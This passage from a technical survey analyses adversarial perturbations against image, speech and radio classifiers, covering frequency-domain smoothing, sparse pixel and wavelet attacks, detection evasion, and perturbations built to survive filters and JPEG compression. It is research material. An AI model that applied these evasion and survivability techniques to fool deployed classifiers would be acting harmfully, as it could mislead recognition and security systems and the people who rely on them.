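With α close to 1, the result is very smooth. For photographs, they used 0.997.

This excludes no perturbations, although they describe it as a hard constraint. The matrix has an inverse, so every perturbation, however rough, corresponds to some z. The roughest patterns may need a z more than 600 times as large as the smoothest ones do, so a gradient search that starts from zero rarely reaches them. The smoothness therefore comes from the path of the search.

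This also helps explain a result that surprised Zhang and colleagues. They expected smoothing to make the attack weaker, but on 1,000 ImageNet photographs it produced shorter perturbations:

| Attack on InceptionV3 | Success | Average L2 length |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 99% | 4.91 |
| Carlini and Wagner, smoothed | 99% | 3.00 |
| PGD with an L2 budget | 100% | 1.80 |
| PGD, smoothed | 96% | 2.10 |

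The two versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack minimise the same quantity over the same set of perturbations, so smoothing cannot change the best possible answer. The original version must have stopped well before reaching it, and the PGD result confirms that much shorter perturbations existed. The researchers judged visibility with a filter that exaggerates local differences in an image, and even then they could not see the smoothed perturbation in most photographs. They gave no quality score and did not test other viewers.

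Smoothness that follows the image is different from keeping only low frequencies. Deng and Karam note that people easily see low-frequency perturbations even when the norm is small. For example, Guo and colleagues' attack keeps one eighth of the frequencies in each direction, so on a 224 by 224 image at the viewing distance used above, its patterns go up to about 2 cycles per degree. At that frequency, the table's threshold is about 2 grey levels for a single block, and it is usually lower for a pattern that fills the whole image. The usual 8-level budget is therefore far above the threshold.

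At the same pixel budget, the finest patterns are the hardest to see at a normal viewing distance. Smooth changes can still be less noticeable if they are much weaker or follow shapes already in the image. The choice of band also affects how much the model's output changes, so an attacker may need a larger change in a band where changes are harder to see.

A more recent method, IFAP, is meant to avoid the choice between fine and coarse patterns. Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026) describes the method, which Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda published in December 2025. IFAP computes a perturbation from the model's gradients, then reshapes it in the DCT domain so that its strength at each frequency follows the spectrum of the image. Yoshida and Okuda tested it on images of house numbers, general objects and textures such as terrain and fabric. The university reports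 that IFAP fooled a wide range of networks and that its altered images looked more like the originals than those from existing methods, but gives no success rates.

Yoshida and Okuda also introduced Freq_Cossim, a score for how closely the perturbation's spectrum matches the image's. If it is an ordinary cosine similarity, making the perturbation ten times stronger would not change the score. A matching spectrum also does not ensure that the perturbation falls where the image's detail would hide it. In a photograph of grass under a clear sky, the spectrum of the whole image reflects the fine detail of the grass, and a perturbation with the same spectrum would be visible on the sky.

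### Quality scores and human viewers

Most of these studies rely on a few scores described in *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision. PSNR compares the largest possible signal with the average squared error, in decibels. A change of 8 grey levels at every pixel gives 30 dB, whatever its pattern. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure. LPIPS and FID use neural networks, which may themselves miss some changes. FID also describes a whole set of images, so a set can score well even if a few of its images are obviously altered.

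Chen and colleagues used the same scores to compare several attacks on ImageNet. Their own attack, AdvINN, exchanges wavelet detail between the original image and one that represents the wrong class.

| Attack | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.881 | 0.216 | 35.0 | 90.2% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.977 | 0.062 | 11.5 | 91.7% |
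| AdvDrop | 0.977 | 0.064 | 9.7 | 100% |
| SSAH | 0.991 | 0.035 | 5.2 | 99.8% |
| AdvINN, best version | 0.996 | 0.012 | 1.6 | 100% |

These scores depend heavily on the settings. On CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, Chen and colleagues report an FID of 123 for AdvDrop, while Luo and colleagues report 16. PGD is at a disadvantage in such comparisons because it tends to use most of its pixel budget even when a smaller change would be enough.

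Tests with people show more directly that the norm does not determine visibility. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks on models that process images and text, all with an L∞ budget of 16/255. Ten people each looked at 40 images and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the other two. The test ranks the attacks by how visible they are, but it does not show that any is invisible, because all 40 images were altered and participants had to pick exactly half.

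In a separate test from the same study, half of the images were unaltered. People identified 42% of the attacked images at a budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. At the lower budget, they also made more mistakes on unaltered images. Interpreting such a test requires both error rates, because someone who labels every image "clean" misses every attack even if they can see the perturbations.

Smaller budgets make detection harder. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers did no better than chance at detecting perturbations of 4/255 in face images. By contrast, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used an image altered by 8/255 to show participants what a highly perturbed image looks like. Visibility also depends on the image and the shape of the perturbation, so neither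 budget is a general threshold.

A perturbation's placement can affect its visibility even more than its size does. *IAP* (2025) tested an attack that changes only a patch of the image, placed where people are unlikely to notice it. In the study, 28 people with machine-learning experience viewed pairs of attacked and clean images and correctly identified 4.2% of these patches, compared with 94.5% of patches from a version of PGD. This supports hiding changes according to the image's content, but the study didn't test a limit on DCT coefficients.

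Researchers' claims that their attacks are invisible can be unreliable. *SCOOTER* (2025) collected more than 30,000 ratings of images from "unrestricted" attacks, which aim for a natural-looking result instead of keeping the change within a norm budget. People easily distinguished these images from real ones, although earlier papers had called such attacks imperceptible.

### Detection by computer

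Invisibility to people and invisibility to a detector are separate properties. In a perfectly flat block of clear sky, for example, the fine DCT coefficients are zero apart from errors of about 0.3 caused by rounding the pixels. Deng and Karam's undoubled threshold for the finest pattern is 34, so a perturbation at that threshold would be at the edge of visibility but more than 100 times the usual rounding error. With camera noise of 2 grey levels, the coefficient would still be about 17 times the noise.

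Measured spectra show a similar weakness. *MANI-Pure* (2025), a paper on cleaning attacked images, found that the spectra of attacked images resemble those of clean images at low and middle frequencies but have irregular peaks at high frequencies. A detector could look for those peaks, but its accuracy would depend on how much clean images vary, since a photograph of gravel or fabric also contains strong fine detail.

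AdvDrop would leave a different trace. If the attack uses a table entry of 20 for some frequency, the coefficients at that frequency cluster around multiples of 20 in every block. Rounding the pixels blurs each cluster by only about 0.3, so a histogram of the coefficients would still show gaps between the clusters. Ordinary JPEG files have similar gaps, so the detector would also have to identify the attack's table as unusual.

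In *T-MLA*, an attack on neural image compression, Kalmykov, Dibo and colleagues (2025) try to avoid such traces. They observed that PGD adds fine wavelet detail everywhere, including flat backgrounds where a clean image has almost none. Adding noise to wavelet coefficients would not solve this by itself, because it amounts to adding noise to the pixels. They therefore replace each coefficient w with

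sign(w) · log(exp(|w|) + n)

where n is the noise that the attack searches over. A coefficient of exactly zero stays at zero. With n = 0.005, a coefficient of 0.01 rises by almost the full 0.005, and one of 0.5 rises by only 0.003.

Plots of the wavelet coefficients look much like those of the clean image, and the attacked images have a PSNR of 50 to 55 dB, or a typical change of 0.5 to 0.8 grey levels. But the formula favours weak coefficients, while texture masking hides noise best where the image has strong ones. The attack may therefore be hard to see more because the noise is small than because of where it is placed.

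IFAP is also meant to evade detectors, since noise with the same spectrum as the image would not produce unusual spectral peaks. A detector that compares small regions could still find the noise, for example by checking whether the sky contains the same fine detail as the grass. Zhang and colleagues similarly say that people could not see their attack's perturbation even after magnification, but that an algorithm might still find statistical evidence of it.

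## Can a perturbation be sparse, and in which domain?

A perturbation is sparse if few of its entries are nonzero. An attacker can guarantee sparsity in pixels or in coefficients, but rarely in both when the basis patterns are waves, because each wave covers the whole signal. Perturbations built from a few short wavelets come much closer to being sparse in both, since each wavelet changes only a few pixels.

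Attackers want sparsity in pixels and in coefficients for different reasons. A few changed pixels could correspond to something physical, such as *SparseFool*'s example of raindrops that reflect the sun on a stop sign. Changing only a few coefficients reduces the search space and spreads the change over many pixels, so no single pixel stands out. Someone tampering with a compressed file might also want to alter as few of its stored numbers as possible.

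If the attacker decides in advance which entries may change, the allowed perturbations form a subspace, and a synthesis map can guarantee the sparsity limit exactly. Usually, though, the attacker chooses the entries during the search. The allowed set is then no longer a subspace, because two perturbations that each change one pixel can add up to one that changes two. Projection can still enforce the limit by keeping the k entries largest in magnitude and setting the rest to zero, which gives the nearest perturbation with at most k nonzero entries. In an orthonormal basis, the same rule applies to coefficients.

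### Spikes and waves

A single click in a recording contains every frequency, and a pure tone lasts for the whole recording. In 1989, David Donoho and Philip Stark proved an exact limit of this kind, called an uncertainty principle. As *Classification of incompatibility for two orthonormal bases* (2022) states it, every nonzero signal of N samples satisfies

(number of nonzero samples) × (number of nonzero Fourier coefficients) ≥ N.

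A 64-sample signal with a single spike has 64 nonzero Fourier coefficients. A signal of the same length with eight equal spikes, one at every eighth sample, has only eight nonzero coefficients, one at every eighth frequency. In both cases, the number of nonzero samples times the number of nonzero coefficients is 64. The second signal has 16 nonzero samples and coefficients in total, the fewest possible for a nonzero signal of this length.

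This example is fragile. Candès and Romberg point out in *Quantitative Robust Uncertainty Principles and Optimally Sparse Decompositions* that spikes at the same positions but with different heights almost always contain every frequency. If clipping cuts one of the eight spikes to half its height, all 64 Fourier coefficients become nonzero. If the signal's length N is prime, evenly spaced spikes don't fit, and Terence Tao proved in 2005 that the number of nonzero samples plus the number of nonzero Fourier coefficients is at least N + 1. A signal of 61 samples, eight of them nonzero, therefore has at least 54 nonzero Fourier coefficients.

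Candès and Romberg prove that most choices of positions are much more restrictive than the evenly spaced one. For a signal of 65,536 samples (about four seconds of sound at 16,000 samples per second), evenly spaced spikes need 256 samples and 256 frequencies, a total of 512. If someone instead picks the allowed samples and frequencies at random, their theorem shows that almost certainly no signal fits when the total is about 3,700 or less. Any signal confined to the chosen samples also has at least half its energy outside the chosen frequencies, so allowing a little leakage doesn't help.

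### Any two bases

The limit has a version for every pair of orthonormal bases, which *A survey of uncertainty principles and some signal processing applications* (2012) credits to Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein. Let μ be the largest inner product, ignoring sign, between a pattern of one basis and a pattern of the other. If a signal has s nonzero coefficients in the first basis and k in the second, then

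s · k ≥ 1/μ².

When the first basis is the samples themselves, μ is the largest magnitude of any entry in the second basis's patterns, and the earlier bound |δᵢ| ≤ μ · Σ|cⱼ| gives a short proof. With k nonzero coefficients, Σ|cⱼ| is at most √k · ‖δ‖, so no sample's magnitude can exceed μ√k · ‖δ‖. Squaring this and summing over the s nonzero samples gives ‖δ‖² ≤ s · k · μ² · ‖δ‖², and dividing by ‖δ‖² gives s · k ≥ 1/μ². Every entry of a Fourier wave has magnitude 1/√N, so the bound becomes s · k ≥ N, which is Donoho and Stark's limit. *Uncertainty Relations for Shift-Invariant Analog Signals* (2008) states the general version for real signals, which covers the DCT.

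For the DCT of a 224 by 224 image, μ is at most 2/224. Changing one coefficient therefore changes at least 112² = 12,544 pixels, a quarter of the image. The true number is higher because a cosine wave from this basis is zero on at most one in seven of its 224 samples, so each two-dimensional pattern is nonzero on at least 73% of the pixels. JPEG limits the spread by using 8 by 8 blocks. Changing one brightness coefficient changes all 64 pixels of its block and none outside it.

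### How far a wavelet reaches

Haar wavelets reduce the conflict further. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) gives their two filters, which add or subtract neighbouring samples and divide by √2. Each round of filtering halves the number of samples in each direction, so a coefficient from round j depends on a square of 2ʲ by 2ʲ pixels. Changing that coefficient changes all 4ʲ pixels in that square, each by 1/2ʲ of the coefficient's change.

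| Level | Pixels changed by one coefficient | Change per pixel if the coefficient changes by 16 grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (finest) | 4 | 8 levels |
| 2 | 16 | 4 levels |
| 3 | 64 | 2 levels |
| 4 | 256 | 1 level |
| 5 | 1,024 | ½ level |

An attacker who changes k finest-level Haar coefficients changes at most 4k pixels. The largest entry in any Haar pattern is μ = ½, so the limit 1/μ² is 4. A single finest-level coefficient changes four pixels, so it meets this limit exactly.

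A perturbation that changes few pixels is also fairly sparse in the Haar basis. With five levels, changing one pixel changes 16 coefficients, three at each level and one coarse average. Changing 50 pixels in one colour channel therefore changes at most 800 of the 50,176 coefficients.

### The cost depends on the model

Requiring sparsity can make a perturbation larger, as the earlier linear model with the score 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₄ shows. Lowering the score by 2 takes an L2 length of 0.58 if the perturbation is unrestricted, 0.67 if only one sample may change (the best choice is x₁), and 1 if only one coefficient of the four-pattern basis may change.

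A perturbation that is sparse in the sample domain can be smaller here because much of the model's sensitivity is in x₁. The opposite is true for the score x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄, where a single sample must change by 2 but the coefficient of ½(1, 1, −1, −1) by only 1.

The equivalence between wavelet noise and pixel noise that Kalmykov and colleagues point out no longer holds when the number of nonzero entries is limited. The better domain is then the one where the model's gradient is concentrated in fewer entries.

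### Changing a few pixels

*SparseFool* searches for sparse changes in pixels. It first finds a nearby point on the boundary between two classes and approximates the boundary there with a flat surface. It then changes the pixel value to which the model is most sensitive until the image reaches that surface. If the value hits its limit first, it moves on to the next most sensitive one. Because real boundaries curve, it repeats these steps until the model's answer changes.

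On 4,000 ImageNet photographs, the attack fooled four networks every time. The median share of pixels it changed ranged from 0.14% to 0.29%. For VGG-16, this was about 90 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. Random changes to a similar number of values fooled the networks only 10% to 18% of the time. The attack could also limit how much each value changed. Limits above about 25 grey levels hardly affected the number of pixels it needed. With smaller limits, it changed more pixels and still always succeeded.

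SparseFool tries to keep the number of changed pixels low but sets no maximum. A more recent attack, GRS, which *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduces, guarantees one. It always holds a list of exactly k pixels and swaps some of them for others. The gradient suggests which pixels to swap and sets each new pixel's colour channels to their minimum or maximum. GRS keeps the swap only if the model's margin for the correct answer actually shrinks. After 10,000 steps, these percentages of 1,000 ImageNet images were still classified correctly:

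| Model | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 17.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50, trained on L∞ attacks | 20.3% | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| XCiT-S12, trained on L∞ attacks | 44.6% | 26.4% | 14.5% |

Fifty pixels are 0.1% of such an image. Checking the margin matters because changing a pixel completely is a large step, and the gradient describes only small ones. On ImageNet models, the gradient's estimate of how much a new pixel would help was almost uncorrelated with the actual effect. When GRS accepted every swap without checking, the attack failed on 9 to 24 percentage points more of the images at 50 pixels.

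The changed pixels can be anywhere in the image. *FocusBranch* (2026), a paper on verifying that a network withstands such attacks, contrasts them with patch attacks, whose pixels must also lie close together. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) covers the cases in between with an attack that can favour a few colour values, a few whole pixels or a few groups of neighbouring pixels. The attack uses a smooth approximation of the L0 count, which encourages sparsity but doesn't by itself limit that count.

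An attack that changes few pixels can still be easy to detect. The detector in *USAD* (2026) caught every attack (a detection power of 1.000) in nearly all tests on sparse attacks, including those that changed 10 to 100 pixels.

### Changing a few wavelet coefficients

In *A Zeroth-Order Block Coordinate Descent Algorithm for Huge-Scale Black-Box Optimization*, Cai, Lou and colleagues (2021) search for sparse changes to wavelet coefficients without access to the model's gradient. Each step takes a random block of 170 coefficients and queries the model 52 times with small random changes to them. The method assumes that few coefficients in the block matter, so it fits the 52 responses using nonzero slopes for at most ten coefficients, and changes only those.

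The attack's stated objective penalises the number of changed coefficients, and its procedure also limits that number. With 10,000 queries, the attack can take about 192 steps and change at most 1,920 of an image's 676,353 coefficients. Successful attacks averaged 2,131 queries, or about 41 steps, and so changed at most about 410 coefficients on average.

They attacked Inception-v3 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the results with ZORO, an earlier attack that makes sparse changes to pixels:

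| Attack | Success | Average L2 length | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZORO, on pixels | 90% | 21.1 | 2,950 |
| Wavelets, padded edges | 92% | 14.1 | 2,131 |
| Wavelets, padded edges, large coefficients only | 96% | 13.7 | 1,662 |
| Wavelets, image treated as repeating | 95% | 21.0 | 1,677 |

The padded version has about two and a half times as many coefficients as the image has pixel values, so it is a frame, not a basis. The repeating version, which has exactly as many coefficients as pixel values, needed far fewer queries than ZORO, but its perturbations were just as long. The shorter perturbations in the padded versions may come from the padding. With padding, some patterns lie partly outside the image, so the same step along them changes the image less.

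These perturbations are not sparse in pixels. Cai and colleagues used the db45 wavelet, whose filters are 90 samples long, so even a coefficient at the finest level can affect 8,100 pixels. They value this spread because it makes the altered images look more natural than images with a few conspicuous pixels.

They also attacked a spoken-word recogniser on one-second recordings from SpeechCommands. A continuous wavelet transform with 111 frequencies turned the 16,000 samples into 1,776,000 coefficients. The recogniser gave the attacker's chosen word in 97.9% of cases, after 7,073 queries on average. The perturbation's peak was about half that of the speech, and listeners could hear it as a slight hiss.

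They compared perturbing wavelet coefficients with perturbing samples in attacks that only had to cause some error. Both versions succeeded at least 99.9% of the time. The sample version needed 894 queries, but its perturbations were 1.6 dB louder than the speech. The wavelet version needed 3,452 queries, and its perturbations were 13.9 dB quieter than the speech. They conclude that the wavelet domain is much more effective, but their loudness measure compares only the highest peaks. A perturbation made of a few isolated samples needs high peaks even when its total energy is small, so the measure favours the wavelet version.

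### Changing a whole band

Some wavelet attacks choose bands instead of individual coefficients. Anshumaan, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *WaveTransform*, split an image once into a coarse band and three bands of detail, then changed selected bands according to the sign of the gradient. Each band contains a quarter of the coefficients, so this is a much weaker form of sparsity. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 network's accuracy fell as follows:

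| Bands changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.38% |
| Coarse band | 3.11% |
| Horizontal detail | 7.10% |
| Vertical detail | 6.56% |
| Diagonal detail | 13.77% |
| All three detail bands | 1.03% |
| All four bands | 0.16% |

Part of the attack's perturbation lies outside the selected bands. The attack starts by adding random noise to every pixel, and on average three quarters of that noise's energy lies outside any one band. Later steps update only the selected band, so most of the noise remains. Clipping the pixels adds more energy outside the band. The results for single bands may therefore overstate what an attack confined to one band could do.

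Wavelet packets split every band again, whereas an ordinary wavelet transform keeps splitting only the coarse band, so packets let the attacker choose among narrower bands. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) splits images three times, into eight bands, and attacks the coarsest band together with two bands of finer detail. Its search is similar to the random search by Guo, Gardner and colleagues, but each step changes a few unused coefficients in one band.

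On CIFAR-10, this attack succeeded on 99.5% of images with all three bands and 95.5% with the coarsest band alone. The two detail bands, each used alone, gave success rates of 63.7% and 82.2%. On ImageNet, the attack had a 99.2% success rate against ResNet-50, with an average of 426 queries. The older attack by Guo, Gardner and colleagues had a 98.4% success rate with 560 queries, but its perturbations were less than half as long.

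The ImageNet results include a visibility index, defined as 1,000 times the L2 length divided by the number of changed pixel values. For DenseNet-121, the average length was 12.53 and the average index was 0.084, which implies that about 149,000 of the 150,528 values changed. The perturbations therefore changed almost every pixel, even though they used only three of eight bands.

### Changing one entry in a compressed file

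Vector quantisation compresses an image by dividing it into small blocks and replacing each with the most similar block from a fixed list, the codebook. The file stores only the position, or index, of each chosen block in the codebook. *One-Index Vector Quantization Based Adversarial Attack on Image Classification* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that changes the index of a single block, so only that block changes in the decoded image.

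The decoder looks up blocks in a codebook instead of adding up weighted patterns, so a codebook is not a basis. This makes a gradient search difficult, since block 57 may look nothing like block 58. Fan and colleagues sort the codebook so that blocks with nearby indexes look similar, then use an evolutionary search. The search keeps 50 candidate changes, combines them into new ones, and retains those that most reduce the model's confidence in the right class. For a colour image, each candidate consists of a location and three new indexes, one for each colour channel, so changing "one index" can mean changing three numbers in the file.

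They tested 500 images from each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST:

| Network | Success on CIFAR-10 | Success on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 44.8% | 93.6% |
| NIN | 56.4% | 23.0% |
| VGG16 | 52.8% | 64.8% |

The average success rate was 55.9%, and the networks' average confidence in their wrong answers was 77.4%. The paper's abstract mistakenly lists these figures as the success rates on the two datasets. On CIFAR-10, the full method succeeded 51.3% of the time, compared with 43.8% for random changes with the same number of attempts. Most of the effect therefore comes from replacing a block at all, rather than from the search. CIFAR-10 images are also very small, so one block covers a larger share of the picture than it would in an ordinary photograph.

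### Sparsity in the final image

Clipping and rounding preserve a limit on the number of changed pixels, because a pixel that the attacker left alone already has a valid whole-number value, which neither operation changes. They usually break a limit on the number of DCT coefficients, just as they break a band limit.

Haar wavelets at the finest level are an intermediate case. Clipping or rounding can make up to 16 coefficients nonzero for each changed square of 2 by 2 pixels, but the change stays inside that square. An attacker can avoid rounding error by changing only one coefficient in each square, by an even number of grey levels, so that every affected pixel moves by a whole number of levels.

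| What the attacker limits to k | Pixels that can change | After clipping and rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | k | Still at most k pixels |
| DCT coefficients of the whole image | Up to all of them | Usually no longer k coefficients |
| Haar coefficients at level j | At most 4ʲ · k | The same pixel limit, but possibly more coefficients |
| Locations in a vector-quantised file | Those in k blocks | Still k locations in the file |

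The last row differs because the attacker delivers the compressed file itself. The decoder produces the pixels afterwards, so decoding can't change how many stored indexes the attacker altered. The same would hold for an attacker who edits the stored coefficients of a JPEG file or a JPEG 2000 file, which uses wavelets. The guarantee no longer holds if someone opens the image and saves it again, because the program then computes new coefficients from the decoded pixels.

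## Can a perturbation be guaranteed to survive filtering, compression and other defences?

An attacker can guarantee that a perturbation passes unchanged through an ideal filter by using only frequencies that the filter keeps. Real filters also weaken and delay the frequencies they let through, but an attacker who knows the filter can still guarantee a minimum strength for the filtered perturbation. Compression is harder to plan for because it rounds numbers, and the effect of rounding depends on the underlying image. Even a perturbation that survives intact may fail to fool the model.

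### Ideal and real filters

An ideal filter P keeps every coefficient in a band and sets the rest to zero. Filtering is linear, so P(x + δ) = Px + Pδ. If δ lies in the band, then Pδ = δ, and the model receives Px + δ. The attack may still fail, because the attacker computed δ for x, not for Px. If the input also lies in the band, the filter changes nothing and the attack works as before.

Attacker and defender must define the band in the same basis, because a Fourier filter can change even a low-frequency DCT wave.

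Real filters have no sharp edge. They multiply each Fourier wave by a gain and shift its phase, so a perturbation stays in its band but changes shape. A Butterworth filter, a common smooth design, passes about 71% of a wave's amplitude at its nominal edge. Chebyshev filters cut off more steeply, but their gain ripples. If the gain is at least m throughout the attacker's band, the filtered perturbation Hδ satisfies

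‖Hδ‖ ≥ m‖δ‖.

This guarantees a minimum strength but not the effect on the model. In the earlier linear example, the score had a coefficient of 2 on each of the two slow patterns, and the smallest perturbation that lowered it by 2 had a length of 0.71. If a filter halves the second pattern, the same perturbation lowers the score by only 1.5. An attacker who includes the filter when computing the gradient finds slopes of 2 and 1. The smallest perturbation that lowers the score by 2 then has a length of 0.89.

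An attacker who does not know where the filter cuts off can leave a margin below the likely cutoff. A filter that stops at 3,400 Hz removes 15% of the energy of a perturbation spread evenly from 0 to 4,000 Hz, but none from a perturbation that stops at 3,000 Hz. The defender can't keep narrowing the filter, because the model needs some frequencies to work. The same limit would protect a perturbation like IFAP's, which follows the spectrum of the image.

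Proper resampling works like a filter. Before halving a rate of 16,000 samples per second, a program should remove everything above 4,000 Hz, and a perturbation below that frequency survives. If the program skips this step, a 5,000 Hz tone becomes a 3,000 Hz tone. Image resizing often uses simple averages, which also weaken the waves they keep. Averaging pairs of pixels preserves 92% of the amplitude of a wave that repeats every eight pixels, and 71% if it repeats every four.

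### Radio signals

Radio transmitters encode data by varying a wave's amplitude, frequency or phase in one of several standard ways, called modulation types. An eavesdropper has to identify the modulation type before reading a message. In *Dual-Domain Constraints*, the transmitter adds a perturbation to its signal to mislead the eavesdropper's classifier, and the eavesdropper filters the signal before classifying it.

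The transmitter has a good idea of what the filter must keep, because it chose the signal's bandwidth. The test signals had a sampling rate of 200 kHz and occupied about 135 kHz, so a filter of that width removes the empty third of the spectrum. The classifier distinguished 26 modulation types, and the perturbations had a hundredth of the signal's power. The fooling rates were:

| Attack | Without a filter | After a 135 kHz filter | Drop in points |
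|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 91.88% | 41.08% | 50.80 |
| PGD | 97.65% | 44.62% | 53.03 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 97.01% | 45.26% | 51.75 |
| Minimum-power attack | 92.55% | 44.07% | 48.48 |
| Band-limited PGD | 92.84% | 90.17% | 2.67 |

The filter removed only 25% to 31% of the four ordinary perturbations' power relative to the signal, but more than halved their fooling rates. These perturbations probably relied heavily on frequencies where the message has almost no energy. The study gives no fooling rate for filtered signals without a perturbation, so the filter itself may account for part of the remaining 41% to 45% fooling rates.

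The band-limited attack has a frequency constraint and a time constraint. For the frequency constraint, each step passes the gradient through the filter H, takes its sign and moves the signal S by a fixed amount β:

S ← S + β · sign(H∇L)

For the time constraint, the attack computes a heatmap that scores each part of the signal from 0 to 1 by how much it matters to the classifier. It keeps the perturbation where the score is at least 0.6 and sets it to zero elsewhere.

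About 6% of the perturbation's power ended up outside the band, because taking the sign brings back frequencies that H removed and switching the perturbation on and off in time adds more. An attacker could meet the frequency and time constraints exactly by solving them as linear equations. Each signal has 1,024 samples, and the band contains about 691 of its Fourier waves. As long as the time constraint sets fewer than 691 samples to zero, some nonzero perturbations satisfy every equation.

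The attack also worked against three other filter designs, two Chebyshev and one Butterworth. At widths of 135, 145 and 155 kHz, fooling rates for all four designs were between 87.9% and 90.2%. None of these filters was narrower than the band the attacker had assumed, so the test doesn't show what happens when the attacker overestimates the filter's width. An eavesdropper who only wants the modulation type could try a narrower filter and accept some damage to the message.

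In *Spectrum Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2022), Zhang, Yu and colleagues search over the Fourier coefficients in the band. The attack changes only those coefficients, using the sign of their gradients, so the perturbation stays in the band until its samples are clipped to the amplitude limit. After clipping, about 1% of the energy was outside the band, compared with a quarter to a third for three ordinary attacks.

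*Channel-Robust Class-Universal Spectrum-Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks on Modulated Classification Models* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version that uses 31 of the 128 Fourier coefficients. It left 1.7% of the energy outside the band when the attacker altered the received signal directly. For attacks from the transmitter, the researchers trained a network to generate one kind of perturbation for each modulation type. The attack takes the Fourier transform of the network's output, zeroes the high frequencies, and then applies clipping. These perturbations left 8% of the energy outside the band.

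Both papers aim to hide the perturbation from someone who inspects the spectrum, and neither tests it against a filter. A perturbation in the message's band also passes through the intended receiver's filter and might cause errors in the received data. In the 2024 simulations, perturbations added at the transmitter hardly increased the receiver's bit errors, most of which came from channel noise.

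Guesmi and Alouani attack a short-range radar that recognises cars, pedestrians, cyclists and trams. A second transmitter broadcasts noise in a loop, without knowing when the radar will receive. The defender's filter keeps the frequency range containing 95% of the power of ordinary echoes. At the largest noise limit, 0.05, this filter lowered the success rate of an ordinary universal perturbation by 34 points and of one trained on random delays by 20 points. The attack that applied the filter while searching for a perturbation succeeded 84% of the time.

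| Attack | How it enforces the band | Energy outside the band | Tested with a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dual-Domain Constraints* | Filters the gradient, then takes its sign | About 6% | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | Searches coefficients in the band, then clips | About 1% | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024, at the receiver | Searches coefficients in the band, then clips | 1.7% | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024, at the transmitter | Zeroes a network's output outside the band, then clips | 8% | No |
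| Guesmi and Alouani | Filters the noise, then clips | Not reported | Yes |

Confining noise to a narrow band can make it easier to detect. Guesmi and Alouani point out that a radar that checks whether its channel is free could detect the concentrated energy, so they shorten the noise. Cutting it from 600 samples to 50 reduced the average strength of its spectrum to a quarter and its highest peak to an eighth, but the shorter noise also fooled the classifier less often.

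### What JPEG does to a perturbation

With a table entry of q, JPEG's rounding changes a DCT coefficient c as follows:

c → q · round(c/q)

Rounding is not linear, so the fate of a perturbation depends on the coefficient to which the attacker adds it. With a table entry of 20 and a perturbation of 6:

| Original coefficient | After JPEG, no perturbation | After JPEG, with perturbation | Remaining change |
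|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 27 | 20 | 40 | 20 |

When JPEG rounds a coefficient to a multiple of 20, it either deletes this perturbation of 6 or turns it into a change of 20. If the original coefficients are spread evenly between multiples of 20, the change of 20 happens 30% of the time, so the average change is still 6. But in smooth parts of a photograph, most fine-detail coefficients are close to zero, and JPEG deletes nearly every small change to them.

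No frequency band is therefore safe from JPEG, but an attacker who knows the table can construct a perturbation that survives. If the change to each coefficient is a whole multiple of its table entry, such as 20 or 40 in the example, rounding preserves the change exactly, because round(c/q + 1) = round(c/q) + 1. These perturbations form a grid, not a subspace, because halving one can take it off the grid.

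The guarantee holds only if every pixel stays within its valid range. Even then, rounding the pixels can change which multiple of its table entry a coefficient rounds to, if the coefficient is almost halfway between two. Cropping one row of pixels moves the block boundaries and removes the guarantee. Table entries for fine patterns are usually large, so even the smallest change from one multiple to the next may be visible.

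### JPEG as a defence

Standard JPEG is a poor defence because ordinary attacks spread their perturbations over all 64 of its patterns, and its quantization table, designed for human vision, rounds the coarse patterns only lightly. In *Feature Distillation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) instead choose the table to remove perturbations.

If no pixel changes by more than ε, no coefficient of a block can change by more than 8ε. Rounding removes such a change when the original coefficient is already a multiple of q and q is greater than 16ε. The two-pass version of the defence makes the original coefficients multiples of q by compressing the image in the camera, before an attacker can alter it, and then compresses it again before classification. The one-pass version compresses only before classification, so the original coefficients can lie anywhere between two multiples.

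The two-pass defence has an exact guarantee, apart from pixel rounding and clipping, but only for very small budgets. Liu and colleagues use table entries of 20 for the 15 patterns that matter most to the classifier and 30 for the others. An entry of 20 guarantees protection only against pixel changes below 1.25 grey levels. At the common budget of 8 grey levels, every entry would have to exceed 128, which would remove much of the image.

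The defence often removes perturbations that its guarantee doesn't cover, because ordinary perturbations rarely come close to the worst case. If each pixel in a block randomly rises or falls by 2 grey levels, a typical coefficient changes by about 2, and rounding with a table entry of 20 usually removes the change. If an attacker brightens the whole block by 2 levels, one coefficient changes by 16, which is too much to round away. A perturbation built in JPEG's basis can therefore survive under the same limit on the change to each pixel.

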